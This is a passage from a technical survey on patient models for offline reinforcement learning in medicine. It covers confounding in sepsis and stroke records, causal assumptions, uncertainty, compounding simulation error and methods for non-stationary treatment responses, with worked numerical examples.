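| All | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 12 (24%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups, yet 42% of treated patients die, compared with 24% of untreated patients. A learner that works from the bottom row will avoid the drug. If all 100 patients received it, 30% would die, compared with 37.5% if none received it.

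Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found this bias in real records of 21,189 intensive-care stays. They divided patients into 200 states and gave the policy 30 combinations of fluids and vasopressors to choose from. When a state mixed patients who respond differently to treatment, the policy tended to intervene too little. In states built by ordinary clustering, patients in shock received much higher vasopressor doses than others in the same state, evidently because clinicians were acting on information the state left out.

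Liu and colleagues addressed this by weighting the measurements before clustering, using canonical correlation analysis to find the combinations of measurements most closely related to the treatments and outcomes. Within the resulting states, patients with and without shock received more similar doses. Researchers could run the same comparison on any patient model with discrete states and take a large difference in treatment within a state as a warning.

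The remedy probably didn't remove all of the bias. Even with the improved states, the estimated value of a policy that never gave vasopressors and always gave the least fluid was not significantly different from that of the clinicians' policy. This may be partly because many of the patients were not in shock and needed little treatment, but it is still hard to believe that withholding vasopressors from everyone would do so little harm.

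The bias can also affect how a policy responds to a single measurement. Blood lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, so doctors generally treat a rising level as a reason for more support. In an American Medical Informatics Association conference abstract, Ren and Liao report that one learned sepsis policy lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. A second policy, with several safeguards including weights for how likely each treatment was, raised the dose, as expected. To test for this problem without estimating survival, a researcher can change one input, hold the others fixed, and ask a clinician whether the change in dose makes sense.

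### A gain that disappeared

Confounding can also make a learned policy look better than it is. Rhee (2026) wrote *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* in response to claims that learned policies beat physicians by 10 to 32%, including claims for the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis policy from 2018. The study examined drugs that prevent new clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,033 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. Its main analysis covered the 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018.

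The policy chose among six treatments in the acute phase and again at discharge. Its reward depended mainly on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee divided the score by six and reversed its sign, then added a penalty for death and a small bonus for an excellent recovery. Fitted Q-evaluation, a regression method, estimated that the learned policy would earn 0.0069 more reward than the physicians, equivalent to about 4% of one point on the scale. With an extra penalty for early deterioration, the estimated gain grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

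Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's final score $Y$ from information available before treatment, $x_0$, and rewarded only the difference between the result and the prediction:

$$r = -\frac{Y - \hat f(x_0)}{6}.$$

The prediction accounted for 70% of the variation in outcomes. The version with the early deterioration penalty received the same correction for that penalty. The gains shrank:

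| Outcome in the reward | Gain before | Gain after removing baseline severity |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| The same, plus early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0025 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | −0.0004 |

None of the gains in the last column differs significantly from zero.

A true gain should have survived this change. For any policy $\pi$,

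$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y - \hat f(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y] - \mathbb{E}[\hat f(x_0)],$$

and the last term is the same for every policy, because $x_0$ describes the patient before treatment starts. It cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's. Rhee describes the severity as confounding embedded in the reward. The identity suggests that the fault lay in the estimation. Severity has a large effect on disability and the choice of drug a tiny one, so a regression that attributes even a little of the first to the second will produce a gain from nothing.

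The three-month comparison is slightly confounded because the new reward also drops the extra terms for death and excellent recovery, which gives it a smaller range. The one-year comparison keeps the range the same, and the gain disappears. The baseline prediction might also absorb some of the real treatment effect. Rhee estimates that it absorbs at most 27%, and correcting for that would raise the +0.0033 to about +0.0045. In a separate analysis without reinforcement learning, removing severity shrank the signal by 75 to 90%.

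A standard sensitivity check had not revealed the problem. The E-value measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the +0.0101 gain it was about 18, which would normally indicate a very robust result. But the E-value covers only unmeasured factors, and severity was recorded in the data. This preprint has a single author, Rhee, who works at the South Korean company JLK, and other registries may give different results. Even so, the test takes little effort, and any team that reports a gain from past records could run it.

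### What has to be true of the records

A patient model predicts what usually followed a treatment. To choose treatments with it, we need to know what would follow if the policy gave that treatment. Write $S_{t+1}(a)$ for the state the patient would reach after treatment $a$, and $h_t$ for the recorded history. The model can stand in for the patient if

$$p\big(S_{t+1}(a) = s' \mid h_t\big) = p\big(s' \mid h_t,\, A_t = a\big).$$

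The right-hand side comes from the records. Three assumptions together make the two sides equal.

One assumption is consistency, which means that each treatment label in the data stands for a specific treatment, the same one the policy would give. Liu and colleagues' highest fluid category includes everything above 960 millilitres in four hours. One litre and four litres therefore share a label, and a prediction for that label is an average over the amounts clinicians gave.

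Another assumption is that, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Statisticians call this exchangeability or no unmeasured confounding, and the example with hidden shock violates it. Nobody can confirm this assumption from the records alone, so the practical approach is to ask clinicians what they look at before choosing a dose and check that the state contains it. A patient's skin colour or a nurse's concern may influence the decision without appearing as a number in the record.

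The last is positivity, which requires that clinicians sometimes gave each treatment to patients with any given history. This one can be checked, and it often fails. In the stroke registry, 58.9% of patients took two antiplatelet drugs, and only 1.7% took a single antiplatelet drug without a statin. In Rhee's analysis, which did not use reinforcement learning, only 9,900 of 44,974 patients had a 10% to 90% chance of receiving the treatment being studied. For the rest, the model has to extrapolate from patients who differ from them.

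These assumptions also require that one patient's treatment doesn't change another's outcome, which isn't true of antibiotics on a shared ward. Simulating several steps requires data in which patients' states change from one decision to the next. In the stroke data, 98.3% of the state features were practically unchanged between the two decisions, so a model could learn very little about how the illness progresses.

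### Counting what happened next

The simplest patient model sorts patients into a limited number of states and, for each state and treatment, counts how many patients moved to each next state. Raw proportions are unreliable when the counts are small. If two patients out of two recovered, the proportion is 100%, but nobody should rely on it. A Dirichlet prior, which Joshi and colleagues use in their deferral method, adds some imaginary patients to each count. If $n_{s'}$ real patients moved to state $s'$ and the prior adds $\alpha_{s'}$, the estimated probability is

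$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{s'}] = \frac{\alpha_{s'} + n_{s'}}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + n_j)}.$$

The calculation also gives a posterior distribution for the unknown probabilities $\theta$. It is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\alpha_{s'} + n_{s'}$.

Take two possible next states, relapse and no relapse. A uniform prior adds one imaginary patient to each. If 2 of 8 patients relapsed, the estimated risk is $3/10 = 0.30$, with a standard deviation of

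$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{11}} \approx 0.14.$$

If 200 of 800 relapsed, the estimate is $201/802 \approx 0.25$, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The raw proportion is 25% in both cases, but with 8 patients the true risk could plausibly be between 7 and 60%, whereas with 800 it is probably between 22 and 28%.

A uniform prior that adds one imaginary transition to each possible next state can outweigh the data when there are many states. Liu and colleagues had 335,703 transitions for 200 states and 30 treatments, an average of 56 for each of the 6,000 state-treatment combinations. This prior would add 200 imaginary transitions to those 56 real ones, and the model would predict that almost anything could happen next. A more sensible prior of $1/200$ for each next state adds one imaginary transition in total.

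The main advantage of counts is that a clinician can look up how many patients each prediction is based on. But the states have to be coarse, or many will contain too few patients. Coarse states group together patients who differ in severity, which brings back the confounding described above. Counts in one state also don't inform predictions for neighbouring states. If the boundary between two states is a haemoglobin of 10, data from fifty patients at 9.9 don't affect the prediction for a patient at 10.1.

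### Networks that disagree

A neural network can learn from patients on both sides of that boundary. It takes the measurements and a dose as numbers and typically predicts a mean and a variance for each measurement at the next visit. It can learn that a drug works less well in heavier patients without anyone defining weight categories. But a single network will produce a precise-looking prediction even for a patient unlike anyone in the data.

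An ensemble is a group of networks, often five or so, trained on the same task from different random starting points and often on different random samples of the patients. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful and diverge where data are sparse, so the spread of their predictions measures how poorly the data constrain them. Methods that penalise uncertain treatments often rely on this spread. A Bayesian neural network serves a similar purpose by keeping a distribution over its weights. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier patient models of this type.

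Networks with the same design may extrapolate in the same direction, so an ensemble's predictions for an out-of-distribution patient can be similar and still wrong. A useful test is to leave a whole group of patients, such as everyone over 85, out of the training data and check whether the networks' predictions differ more for that group.

### A hidden state learned from incomplete charts

Both approaches assume a usable patient state at every step, which intensive care charts rarely provide. The last lactate measurement may be three or twenty hours old, and clinicians often stop ordering a test because the patient is improving. medDreamer is a latent model, meaning it learns its own compressed description of the patient from an incomplete series of measurements. For each type of measurement, it receives the value, if there is one, and the time since the previous value. It also computes interactions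 between pairs of measurements.

The model has two ways to reach the next hidden state. If $z$ stands for the hidden state, $a$ for the treatment and $m$ for the measurements, they are

$$q(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, m_{t+1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The first uses the new measurements $m_{t+1}$, and the second predicts without them. Training brings the two closer, so that the second can eventually simulate a patient on its own. Other parts of the network reconstruct the measurements from the hidden state and predict the reward and whether the stay has ended. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy in two phases. In the first phase, the policy learned from 50 recorded steps followed by 10 simulated ones, and in the second, from simulated stretches of 15 steps.

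Treating gaps as information seems to help. Filling them with the nearest available value instead lowered one estimate of the policy's value from 0.27 to 0.20. Relying on the gaps carries a risk, though, because their pattern reflects when clinicians order tests, which might change once a learned policy is advising them.

The estimates cover 21,233 patients with sepsis and 21,595 on ventilators, and use only past records. For sepsis, the reported estimated mortality is 14.25%, compared with 16.87% for a policy trained in a Bayesian neural network and 17.53% for one trained in a mixture model, a simpler statistical approach. By another estimate, the mixture model's policy did worse than choosing treatments at random.

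These numbers are questionable. The 14.25% lies outside its stated 95% interval of 14.6 to 17.5%. For ventilation, the estimated mortality fell from 18.27 to 12.44%, a relative reduction of about a third, but *World Models* (2026), a survey that includes medDreamer, gives 16.0%. The medDreamer paper also shows that the model reproduces blood pressure curves well when many values are missing. This suggests that the hidden state retains information about blood pressure, but it does not test the model's predictions for doses the patient never received.

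### Using known physiology

Mechanistic models start from equations that physiologists already trust and use the data only to set their parameters. Rogg and colleagues' model of red-cell production, which plans doses for anaemia, is one example, and equations for tumour growth play the same part in cancer treatment. In sepsis, *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* combines a learned representation of the patient with a Windkessel model, which treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir. In the simplest version,

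$$C\,\frac{dP}{dt} = Q - \frac{P}{R},$$

where $P$ is blood pressure, $Q$ the flow from the heart, $R$ the resistance of the vessels and $C$ their elasticity. When the pressure is steady, $P = QR$.

Two patients can have the same pressure of 60 for different reasons. One, with a flow of 5 litres a minute and a resistance of 12, has vessels that are too wide and needs a vasopressor. The other, with a flow of 3 and a resistance of 20, has too little blood in circulation and needs fluid. A model given only pressure would treat them alike. According to the paper, doctors choose between fluids and vasopressors by judging which of these problems the patient has.

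An equation with a few parameters needs far less data than a network, and it can make reasonable predictions for doses outside the recorded range. Because the drug's effect is built into the equation, the prediction doesn't depend entirely on which patients received the drug, though confounding can still affect the fitted parameters. A mechanistic model includes only the effects that someone wrote into it, so equations for red-cell production can't predict strokes, however many patients contribute data. For delayed side effects, it may be best to combine equations for the well-understood response to the drug with a learned component for the late complications.

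### Can a generative model of records stand in for the patient?

Generative models of health records learn to continue a patient's record, much as a language model continues a text. Delphi-2M, published in 2025, forecasts a person's later diagnoses from earlier ones. *World Models* describes other models that forecast laboratory results, medication changes and deterioration. Because such a model can produce any number of plausible futures, it may seem suitable as a simulator for trying out treatments.

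However, these models learn what happened under the care that patients received. When medication is one of the events in the forecast, the model learns clinicians' prescribing habits as well as the course of the illness. If we force the next event to be "no vasopressor", the model will continue the record as it usually continued for patients whose clinicians saw no need for the drug. In the table above, such patients had a 24% risk of death, but if clinicians withheld the drug from everyone, the risk would be 37.5%. In the notation of causal inference, the model estimates $p(s' \mid h, a)$, but choosing a treatment requires $p(s' \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$, where "do" means that someone sets the treatment regardless of what the clinicians would have chosen. More data or a larger network will not remove this difference.

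If the three causal assumptions held, a generative model could predict the effects of a new treatment policy, as could any patient model. A very detailed history makes one of these assumptions, exchangeability, more plausible. A generative model might therefore work for drugs where doctors' choices are close to arbitrary once the history is known. Its inputs would need to include doses and their timing, and ideally its predictions would be compared with randomised trials. Even without any of this, it can forecast what will happen if practice stays the same, which provides a baseline for measuring a new policy's harm rate.

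### Separating chance from ignorance

A patient model can be unsure about an outcome because it has seen too few patients (epistemic uncertainty) or because similar patients really do fare differently (aleatoric uncertainty). The law of total variance separates them. If $Y$ is the outcome and $\theta$ the unknown parameters of the model,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

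For an ensemble, the aleatoric part is the average of the variances that the networks predict, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. Suppose five networks predict next month's haemoglobin as 10.4, 10.5, 10.5, 10.5 and 10.6, each with a variance of 0.25. The epistemic part is 0.004, less than 2% of the total. For another patient they predict 9.6, 10.1, 10.5, 11.0 and 11.3, again with a variance of 0.25 each. The average is still 10.5, but the epistemic part is now 0.37, or 60% of the total. A clinician could reduce the uncertainty about the second patient by ordering another test or finding more data on similar patients.

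In the relapse example, let $Y$ be 1 if the next patient relapses and 0 otherwise. With 8 patients in the data, the total variance of $Y$ is $0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.21$, of which 0.019, or 9%, is epistemic. The epistemic share is this small, even though the risk estimate is very poor, because a single yes-or-no outcome varies so much by chance. With 800 patients, the share is about 0.1%. If we instead predict the proportion of relapses among the next 100 such patients, much of the chance variation averages out. With 8 patients in the data, the aleatoric variance falls to 0.0019 and the epistemic variance stays at 0.019, so the epistemic share is 91%. A hospital choosing a policy for hundreds of patients should look at the epistemic share for a group of patients rather than for a single patient.

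Joshi and colleagues applied this decomposition to the long-term outcome of a simulated patient. Epistemic uncertainty accounted for 0.233 of a total variance of 26.19 in their synthetic example and 34.2 of 3,418 in a diabetes simulator, or about 1% in each. They conclude that the variability of the environment was the main source of uncertainty. That may be right, but the relapse example is a reason not to treat a small share as proof of a good model. When they used one sampled model instead of many, and so ignored epistemic uncertainty, results barely changed in the two simulated settings, but the estimated value fell from 14.8 to 9.3 in one of their two studies of HIV records.

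Neither part of the variance includes bias from the records. With a hundred times as many patients, a model trained on the table with hidden shock would still estimate the untreated risk at 24%, and its epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero.

### How small errors grow

Looking for delayed harm requires simulating many steps, and each simulated state becomes the input for the next step. If the model has a probability $\varepsilon$ at every step of producing a state the real patient would not have reached, the probability that it makes no such error in $H$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, that is 78% after 12 steps, 62% after 24 and 30% after 60.

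The effect on a policy's estimated value grows faster than the number of steps. By step $t$ the simulation has gone off course with a probability of at most $t\varepsilon$. If each month in range scores 1, the error in the total score is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} t\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2},$$

or 1.6 months over a year and 6 months over two years. This is a worst case. Real errors partly cancel, and some patients who go off course still end up in range.

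Whether an error grows or fades also depends on the illness. Suppose the model overestimates haemoglobin by $\delta$ each month, and a fraction $k$ of any existing error carries over to the next. After $H$ months the accumulated error is

$$e_H = \delta\,\frac{1 - k^H}{1 - k},$$

or $H\delta$ if $k = 1$. With $\delta = 0.1$ grams per decilitre and $k = 0.8$, the body pulls the level back and the error after a year is 0.47. At $k = 1$ it is 1.2, and at $k = 1.1$ it is 2.1. The target range for the dialysis patient is only 1 to 1.5 wide, so in the last two cases a month-12 forecast is nearly useless, although the model is off by just 0.1 at each visit. Unstable conditions such as shock may behave more like the last case, and they are where clinicians most want a forecast.

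Xu and colleagues tried different numbers of simulated steps in the first phase of training. The policy's estimated value was 0.26 with 5 steps, 0.27 with 10, 0.22 with 30 and 0.24 with 50. They attribute the drop after 10 steps to drift from the patient's true course. Compounding error would have that effect, but the fall isn't steady, and the differences are small and reported without intervals. The second phase of medDreamer's training limits drift by starting many 15-step simulations from recorded states. A 15-step simulation can't capture a harm that appears at step 40 unless the model's estimate of later value already includes it.

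The model can also use longer time steps. A monthly model needs 24 steps to reach a stroke two years away, whereas a daily model needs 730. Each monthly prediction is harder, and the policy can't react within the month, so the best step length depends on how quickly the treatment acts and how late the harm appears.

Whatever the step length, researchers should test the model over the whole period they intend to simulate, because a low error at the next visit is weak evidence of a low error at month 24. They can start from the first recorded state of each patient held out of training, feed in the treatments that the patient received, and compare the simulated state at month 24 with the recorded one. This test covers only treatments that clinicians chose, so a model that passes it can still be wrong about a policy that departs from their practice.

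## Modelling patients whose response changes over time

A patient model can pass such a test and still lead to bad treatment decisions next year. The models described so far estimate one transition $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ from all the records together, which assumes that a treatment's effect on a patient in a given state does not change over time. When that assumption fails, the dynamics are non-stationary, and the transition needs a time index, $T_t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.

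### Drift, and change that treatment causes

Some changes would happen whatever clinicians prescribed. Patients age, a new pathogen arrives, or a hospital adopts a new protocol for ventilation. Other changes result from earlier treatment, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, the body develops tolerance to a painkiller, or people stop noticing a daily reminder. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind passive non-stationarity, the second kind active, and a mixture of the two hybrid. It gives health care over several decades as an example of the hybrid kind, because hospitals change for reasons unrelated to treatment, while public health also depends on which treatments were available earlier.

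When a patient's response drifts for reasons unrelated to treatment, a policy can only adapt, for example by dropping a drug that no longer works. When treatment causes the change, today's prescription also affects how well next year's will work. The lost effectiveness is then a delayed side effect, and a policy that mistakes it for drift will keep causing it.

A trend can appear in the records even when patients' responses have not changed. If a new guideline leads clinicians to prescribe a drug more often, the behaviour policy has changed, but the drug may work as before.

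### A fixed response that appears to change

Suppose drug A cures 90% of susceptible infections and 10% of resistant ones, and these two rates never change. Early on, 12.5% of infections are resistant, so the drug works in $0.875 \times 0.9 + 0.125 \times 0.1 = 80\%$ of cases. Later, 75% are resistant and it works in 30%. If the state leaves out resistance, the drug seems to have changed. In general, if $u$ is the omitted variable,

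$$T_t(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_u p_t(u \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, u, a).$$

The transition on the right has no time index, so only the mix of patients, $p_t(u \mid s)$, changes over time. If the state includes resistance, the dynamics are stationary again.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* points out that any source of non-stationarity can be treated as part of an unobserved state. But this helps a hospital only if it can measure that state or infer it from other data.

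### What a pooled model misses

Now suppose the hospital doesn't record resistance. Drug B works in 50% of cases throughout, and half the records for each drug come from the early period. A model that pools both periods estimates

$$\hat p_A = 0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.55, \qquad \hat p_B = 0.50,$$

so it recommends drug A for everyone and never switches. In the late period this policy cures 30% of patients when drug B would cure 50%, a loss of 20 percentage points. Over both periods, it cures 55%, whereas switching at the right time would cure 65%.

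New data correct the mistake slowly. If 1,000 patients received drug A in the early period, the pooled estimate falls below 50% only after more than 1,500 others have received it in the late period. Drug B would have cured about 300 more of those late patients. As with hidden severity, the mistake does not show up as high epistemic uncertainty. With 2,000 patients split equally between the periods, the estimate of 55% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

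### A separate model for each period

The most direct remedy is to estimate $T_t$ separately for each period. This assumes that the response stays roughly constant within a period, but requires no theory about why it changes. It takes a lot of data, because dividing the same records among $K$ periods multiplies the standard error of each estimate by about $\sqrt{K}$. Dividing Liu and colleagues' sepsis records into 12 periods would leave an average of fewer than five transitions for each combination of state and treatment. Even in the two-drug example, if each drug has only 20 patients in the late period, the hospital will pick the wrong drug roughly one time in ten.

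The model's use for future patients also depends on what $t$ measures. If $t$ counts visits since the start of treatment, the next patient will go through the same stages, and the hospital can reuse the model for each stage. Tolerance that typically sets in around the sixth month fits this description. If $t$ is the calendar year, the models describe years that won't return, and using the latest one for next year's patients assumes that the change has stopped. Joshi and colleagues also consider dynamics that change with time in their work on deferral.

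A common compromise is to fit the model only to a sliding window of recent records. A short window picks up changes in the patient's response quickly but gives noisy estimates, while a long one still averages old and new responses together, though less than the pooled model does.

### Recording what has changed

If the hospital tests each infection for resistance, it can give drug A to patients with susceptible infections and drug B to the rest. Assuming that B's 50% success rate applies to both kinds of infection, this policy cures 85% of patients in the early period and 60% in the late one. It does better than switching everyone to drug B, even in the late period, because a quarter of the infections still respond well to A.

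A richer state also lets a policy account for the resistance it causes. If the state includes the level of resistance on the ward, and the model has learned how much a course of drug A raises that level, the Bellman equation subtracts the future loss from the value of prescribing A today. A model indexed only by time would predict that drug A becomes less effective each year, but not connect the decline to the prescriptions.

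Each extra yes-or-no variable halves the average number of patients per state, and the modeller has to know what to measure. When the modeller can't measure the cause directly, the treatment history may serve instead, such as the total dose so far or the time since the last dose, which most records already contain. If patients differ in some hidden way from the start, the modeller may be able to infer that from their histories too, but this requires other methods.

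The constant response that Li and colleagues assume in their HIV test is doubtful, because resistance to these drugs is a well-known problem.

### When prompts stop working

HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app for people with mildly raised blood pressure, used treatment history to deal with habituation. The app could suggest being active up to five times a day for 90 days, according to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019). The researchers had designed its algorithm with data from an earlier 42-day study of 37 sedentary adults. *Did we personalize?* (2023), which analyses data from 91 users, writes the decision as $A_t = 1$ for sending a suggestion and $A_t = 0$ for not sending one. The reward was the logarithm of the user's step count.

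A suggestion may get someone to take a walk now but make them more likely to ignore the next few. A short-horizon reward counts the walk but not this delayed effect. Planning over all 90 days of HeartSteps would account for both, but each user provides at most 450 decisions, which is very little data for learning an effect that builds up over weeks. HeartSteps therefore kept a short-horizon algorithm, a generalisation of Thompson sampling, and added a proxy for the delayed effect. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far.

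The stand-in relies on a "dosage" variable built from the user's history. A simple version is

$$X_{t+1} = \lambda X_t + A_t,$$

where each suggestion adds 1 to the dosage and then fades. At $\lambda = 0.95$ and five decisions a day, a suggestion still counts for 0.77 after a day and 0.17 after a week. Let $V(x)$ be the future reward expected from a user whose dosage is $x$. This can come from a simple model in which only the dosage carries over from one decision to the next. Sending a suggestion then has a future cost of

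$$\eta(x) = \gamma\,\big[V(\lambda x) - V(\lambda x + 1)\big],$$

and the app sends it with the probability that the immediate benefit exceeds $\eta(X_t)$. Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the user has received few suggestions lately and the cost is 0.05, the app sends another 69% of the time. If recent suggestions have raised the cost to 0.15, it does so 31% of the time.

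The penalty can lead a short-horizon algorithm to send fewer prompts without requiring it to simulate the coming weeks. However, it works well only if the designers' assumptions about habituation are accurate. A user who tires of prompts unusually fast would receive too many of them, and the immediate step counts might not show why.

### Subtracting an outside trend

Sometimes the cause of the change is unknown but affects everyone alike. Tang, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Estimating Long-term Treatment Effects*, use this to predict the long-term difference between two policies from a short randomised experiment. They split each person's measurements $O_t$ into a part $S_t$ that depends on treatment and an outside trend $z_t$ that everyone shares:

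$$O_t = S_t + z_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S_{t+1} \mid S_t = s] = M_i\, s.$$

The matrix $M_i$ describes the dynamics under policy $i$ and doesn't change over time.

Suppose patients have a single health score that starts at 10. It keeps 90% of its value each week under a new treatment and 80% under the old one, so after a week the true scores are 9 and 8. Mild weather adds 3 points for everybody, and the records show 12 and 11. A stationary model fitted to this week would conclude that scores grow by 20% and 10% a week and would extend that growth indefinitely. If we subtract the 3 points, we recover the real decline. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per week, the long-term values are

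$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.9} = 52.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.8} = 35.7,$$

so the new treatment is better by 16.9. Future weather would add the same amount to both values and cancel out, which means nobody has to forecast it.

The algorithm has to estimate those 3 points. It first assumes there is no trend and fits each $M_i$ by least squares. Then it finds the trend that best accounts for the remaining errors in both groups, subtracts it, and fits the $M_i$ again. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

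Because $M_i$ is a matrix, the method needs more data as the number of measurements grows. With 17 measurements, each policy's matrix has 289 entries. The method also assumes that the dynamics are linear and that the trend adds the same amount under every policy. A flu season that affects treated patients more severely would violate the second assumption. So would antibiotic resistance, because treatment contributes to it.

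Tang and colleagues tested the method on experiments in an online store, with seven new policies and four business metrics. They used data from the first five weeks to predict the effect over the following seven weeks. The table gives the median percentage error for each metric. The short-term average predicts that the effect seen so far will continue.

| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Metric 4 |
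|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term average | 133.61% | 66.09% | 106.85% | 37.99% |
| Stationary model | 174.77% | 48.03% | 98.31% | 110.58% |
| Model with outside trend | 64.68% | 62.00% | 48.04% | 67.57% |

Modelling the trend gave smaller errors than the stationary model on three of the four metrics, but an error of 48 to 68% is still large, and there were too few policies to test for statistical significance. The method also did better than the stationary model in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where it predicted results over two days from the first 12 hours of data from 5,000 patients per policy. The outside trend in that test came from meals, which all the simulated patients ate at the same times and in the same amounts. Real patients' meals vary, so the test probably favours the method.

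### Forecasting a policy's performance

A different approach is to forecast a policy's value directly and leave the patient out of it. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, divide the past into episodes, such as a day of one patient's insulin treatment. For each episode $i$, they estimate how the target policy $\pi$ would have done:

$$\hat J_i(\pi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \prod_{l \leq t} \frac{\pi(a_l \mid s_l)}{\pi_{\beta_i}(a_l \mid s_l)}.$$

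The ratios give more weight to treatments that $\pi$ would choose more often than the behaviour policy $\pi_{\beta_i}$ did. The method then fits a curve through the estimates, extends it into the future, and adjusts the policy to raise the forecast.

Suppose drug A's success rate fell steadily over five half-years, from 80 to 70, 60, 50 and 40%. The average is 60%, which favours A over B. A straight line through the five points forecasts 30% for the sixth half-year, which favours B. The forecast is a weighted sum of the past results:

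$$-0.4 \times 80 - 0.1 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 40 = 30.$$

Drug A's early success lowers its forecast success rate because it makes the decline steeper. Chandak and colleagues point out that methods which only average past results, even if they favour recent ones, can't give any result a negative weight and so can't follow a trend. But the forecast is less reliable than the average, with 5.5 times the variance if the five estimates are equally noisy. Extending the same line to the tenth half-year also gives an impossible success rate of −10%.

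A patient model can avoid that absurdity. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that forecasts the quantity causing the change from its recent values, then uses the model for that forecast to find a good policy. Here the quantity would be resistance, which must have risen from 12.5% to 62.5% to produce these success rates. If the forecast is capped at 100%, the model predicts that drug A will still work in 10% of cases in the tenth half-year. This approach requires a quantity that fully accounts for the change and can be measured, even if the measurements are noisy.

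Forecasting a policy's value directly doesn't require such a measurement, but it assumes that performance changes smoothly and that past treatment doesn't cause the change. It also requires the probabilities with which clinicians chose each treatment. Hospitals don't record these, and estimating them from the data can introduce bias.

Since forecasts are uncertain, a hospital may want to test a new policy before adopting it. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan et al., 2020) proposes such a test, called SPIN. SPIN uses one part of the data to find a promising policy and the other part to forecast how well both that policy and the existing one will perform. To estimate the forecasts' uncertainty, it repeatedly flips the signs of the regression errors at random, adds them back to the fitted curve, and refits the curve. It adopts the new policy only if the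 lower end of that policy's forecast range is above the upper end of the existing policy's.

The authors tried SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons. They set the target at 5%, meaning that the method should adopt a worse policy no more than 5% of the time. The actual rates were:

| Method | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
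| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The conventional safety test did worst when change was slow. Fast change makes past results so variable that the test rarely approves a new policy, whereas slow change adds little variation, so the test can approve a policy based on an outdated estimate. This matters in medicine, where gradual drift is easy to ignore. When nothing changed, SPIN's caution reduced its average improvement to 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the conventional test. Under slow change, SPIN's average improvement was higher, at 0.28 compared with 0.12.

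In a diabetes simulator, the two tests led to similar improvements, but only SPIN kept the failure rate near the target. In these experiments, a policy counts as worse if its expected performance is lower, so a policy can pass the test and still harm a minority of patients.

### When the policy itself drives the change

Forecasts of this kind go wrong if past treatment caused the trend. In their 2022 paper on action-dependent change, Chandak and colleagues describe a robot that earns 8 a day by walking or 10 by running. Running wears out its motors, which slightly reduces all later earnings. If each run reduces them by 5%, the robot earns 128 from 20 days of running and 160 from 20 days of walking, even though running earns more than walking on any given day with the same wear. A method that mistakes the wear for drift will recommend running every day.

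The records can mislead in the same way. Suppose clinicians prescribed drug A heavily and resistance rose fast. A policy that used the drug sparingly would also have become less effective during those years, because the same resistant bacteria were circulating. Extending that trend would underestimate the policy, since resistance might have risen more slowly if the hospital had followed it.

The authors' method, OPEN, corrects for this. It assumes that the way performance changes is itself fixed. More precisely, the policy's value in the next episode depends only on its value in this one and on which policy is in use now. OPEN first estimates the value of each past episode, as above. It then uses the weights a second time:

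$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[J_{i+1}(\pi) \mid J_i(\pi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\rho_i\, \hat J_{i+1}(\pi) \mid M_i\big].$$

Here $M_i$ is the environment in episode $i$, the subscript $\beta$ denotes the policies that produced the records, and $\rho_i$ is the product of the probability ratios over the whole episode. The estimate $\hat J_{i+1}(\pi)$ corrects for the treatments given in episode $i+1$, and the extra factor $\rho_i$ corrects for how the treatments in episode $i$ changed what came afterwards.

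Next, OPEN fits a regression that predicts each episode's value from the one before. Noise in the earlier estimate pulls the slope towards zero. If the noise is as large as the true values (in mean square), a real slope of 0.95 is estimated as 0.475, and the model predicts that performance will fall by more than half in each episode instead of by 5%. To prevent this, OPEN predicts the earlier value from still earlier results and uses that prediction instead of the noisy estimate. Economists call this instrumental-variable regression. OPEN then forecasts one episode at a time, using each forecast as the input for the next.

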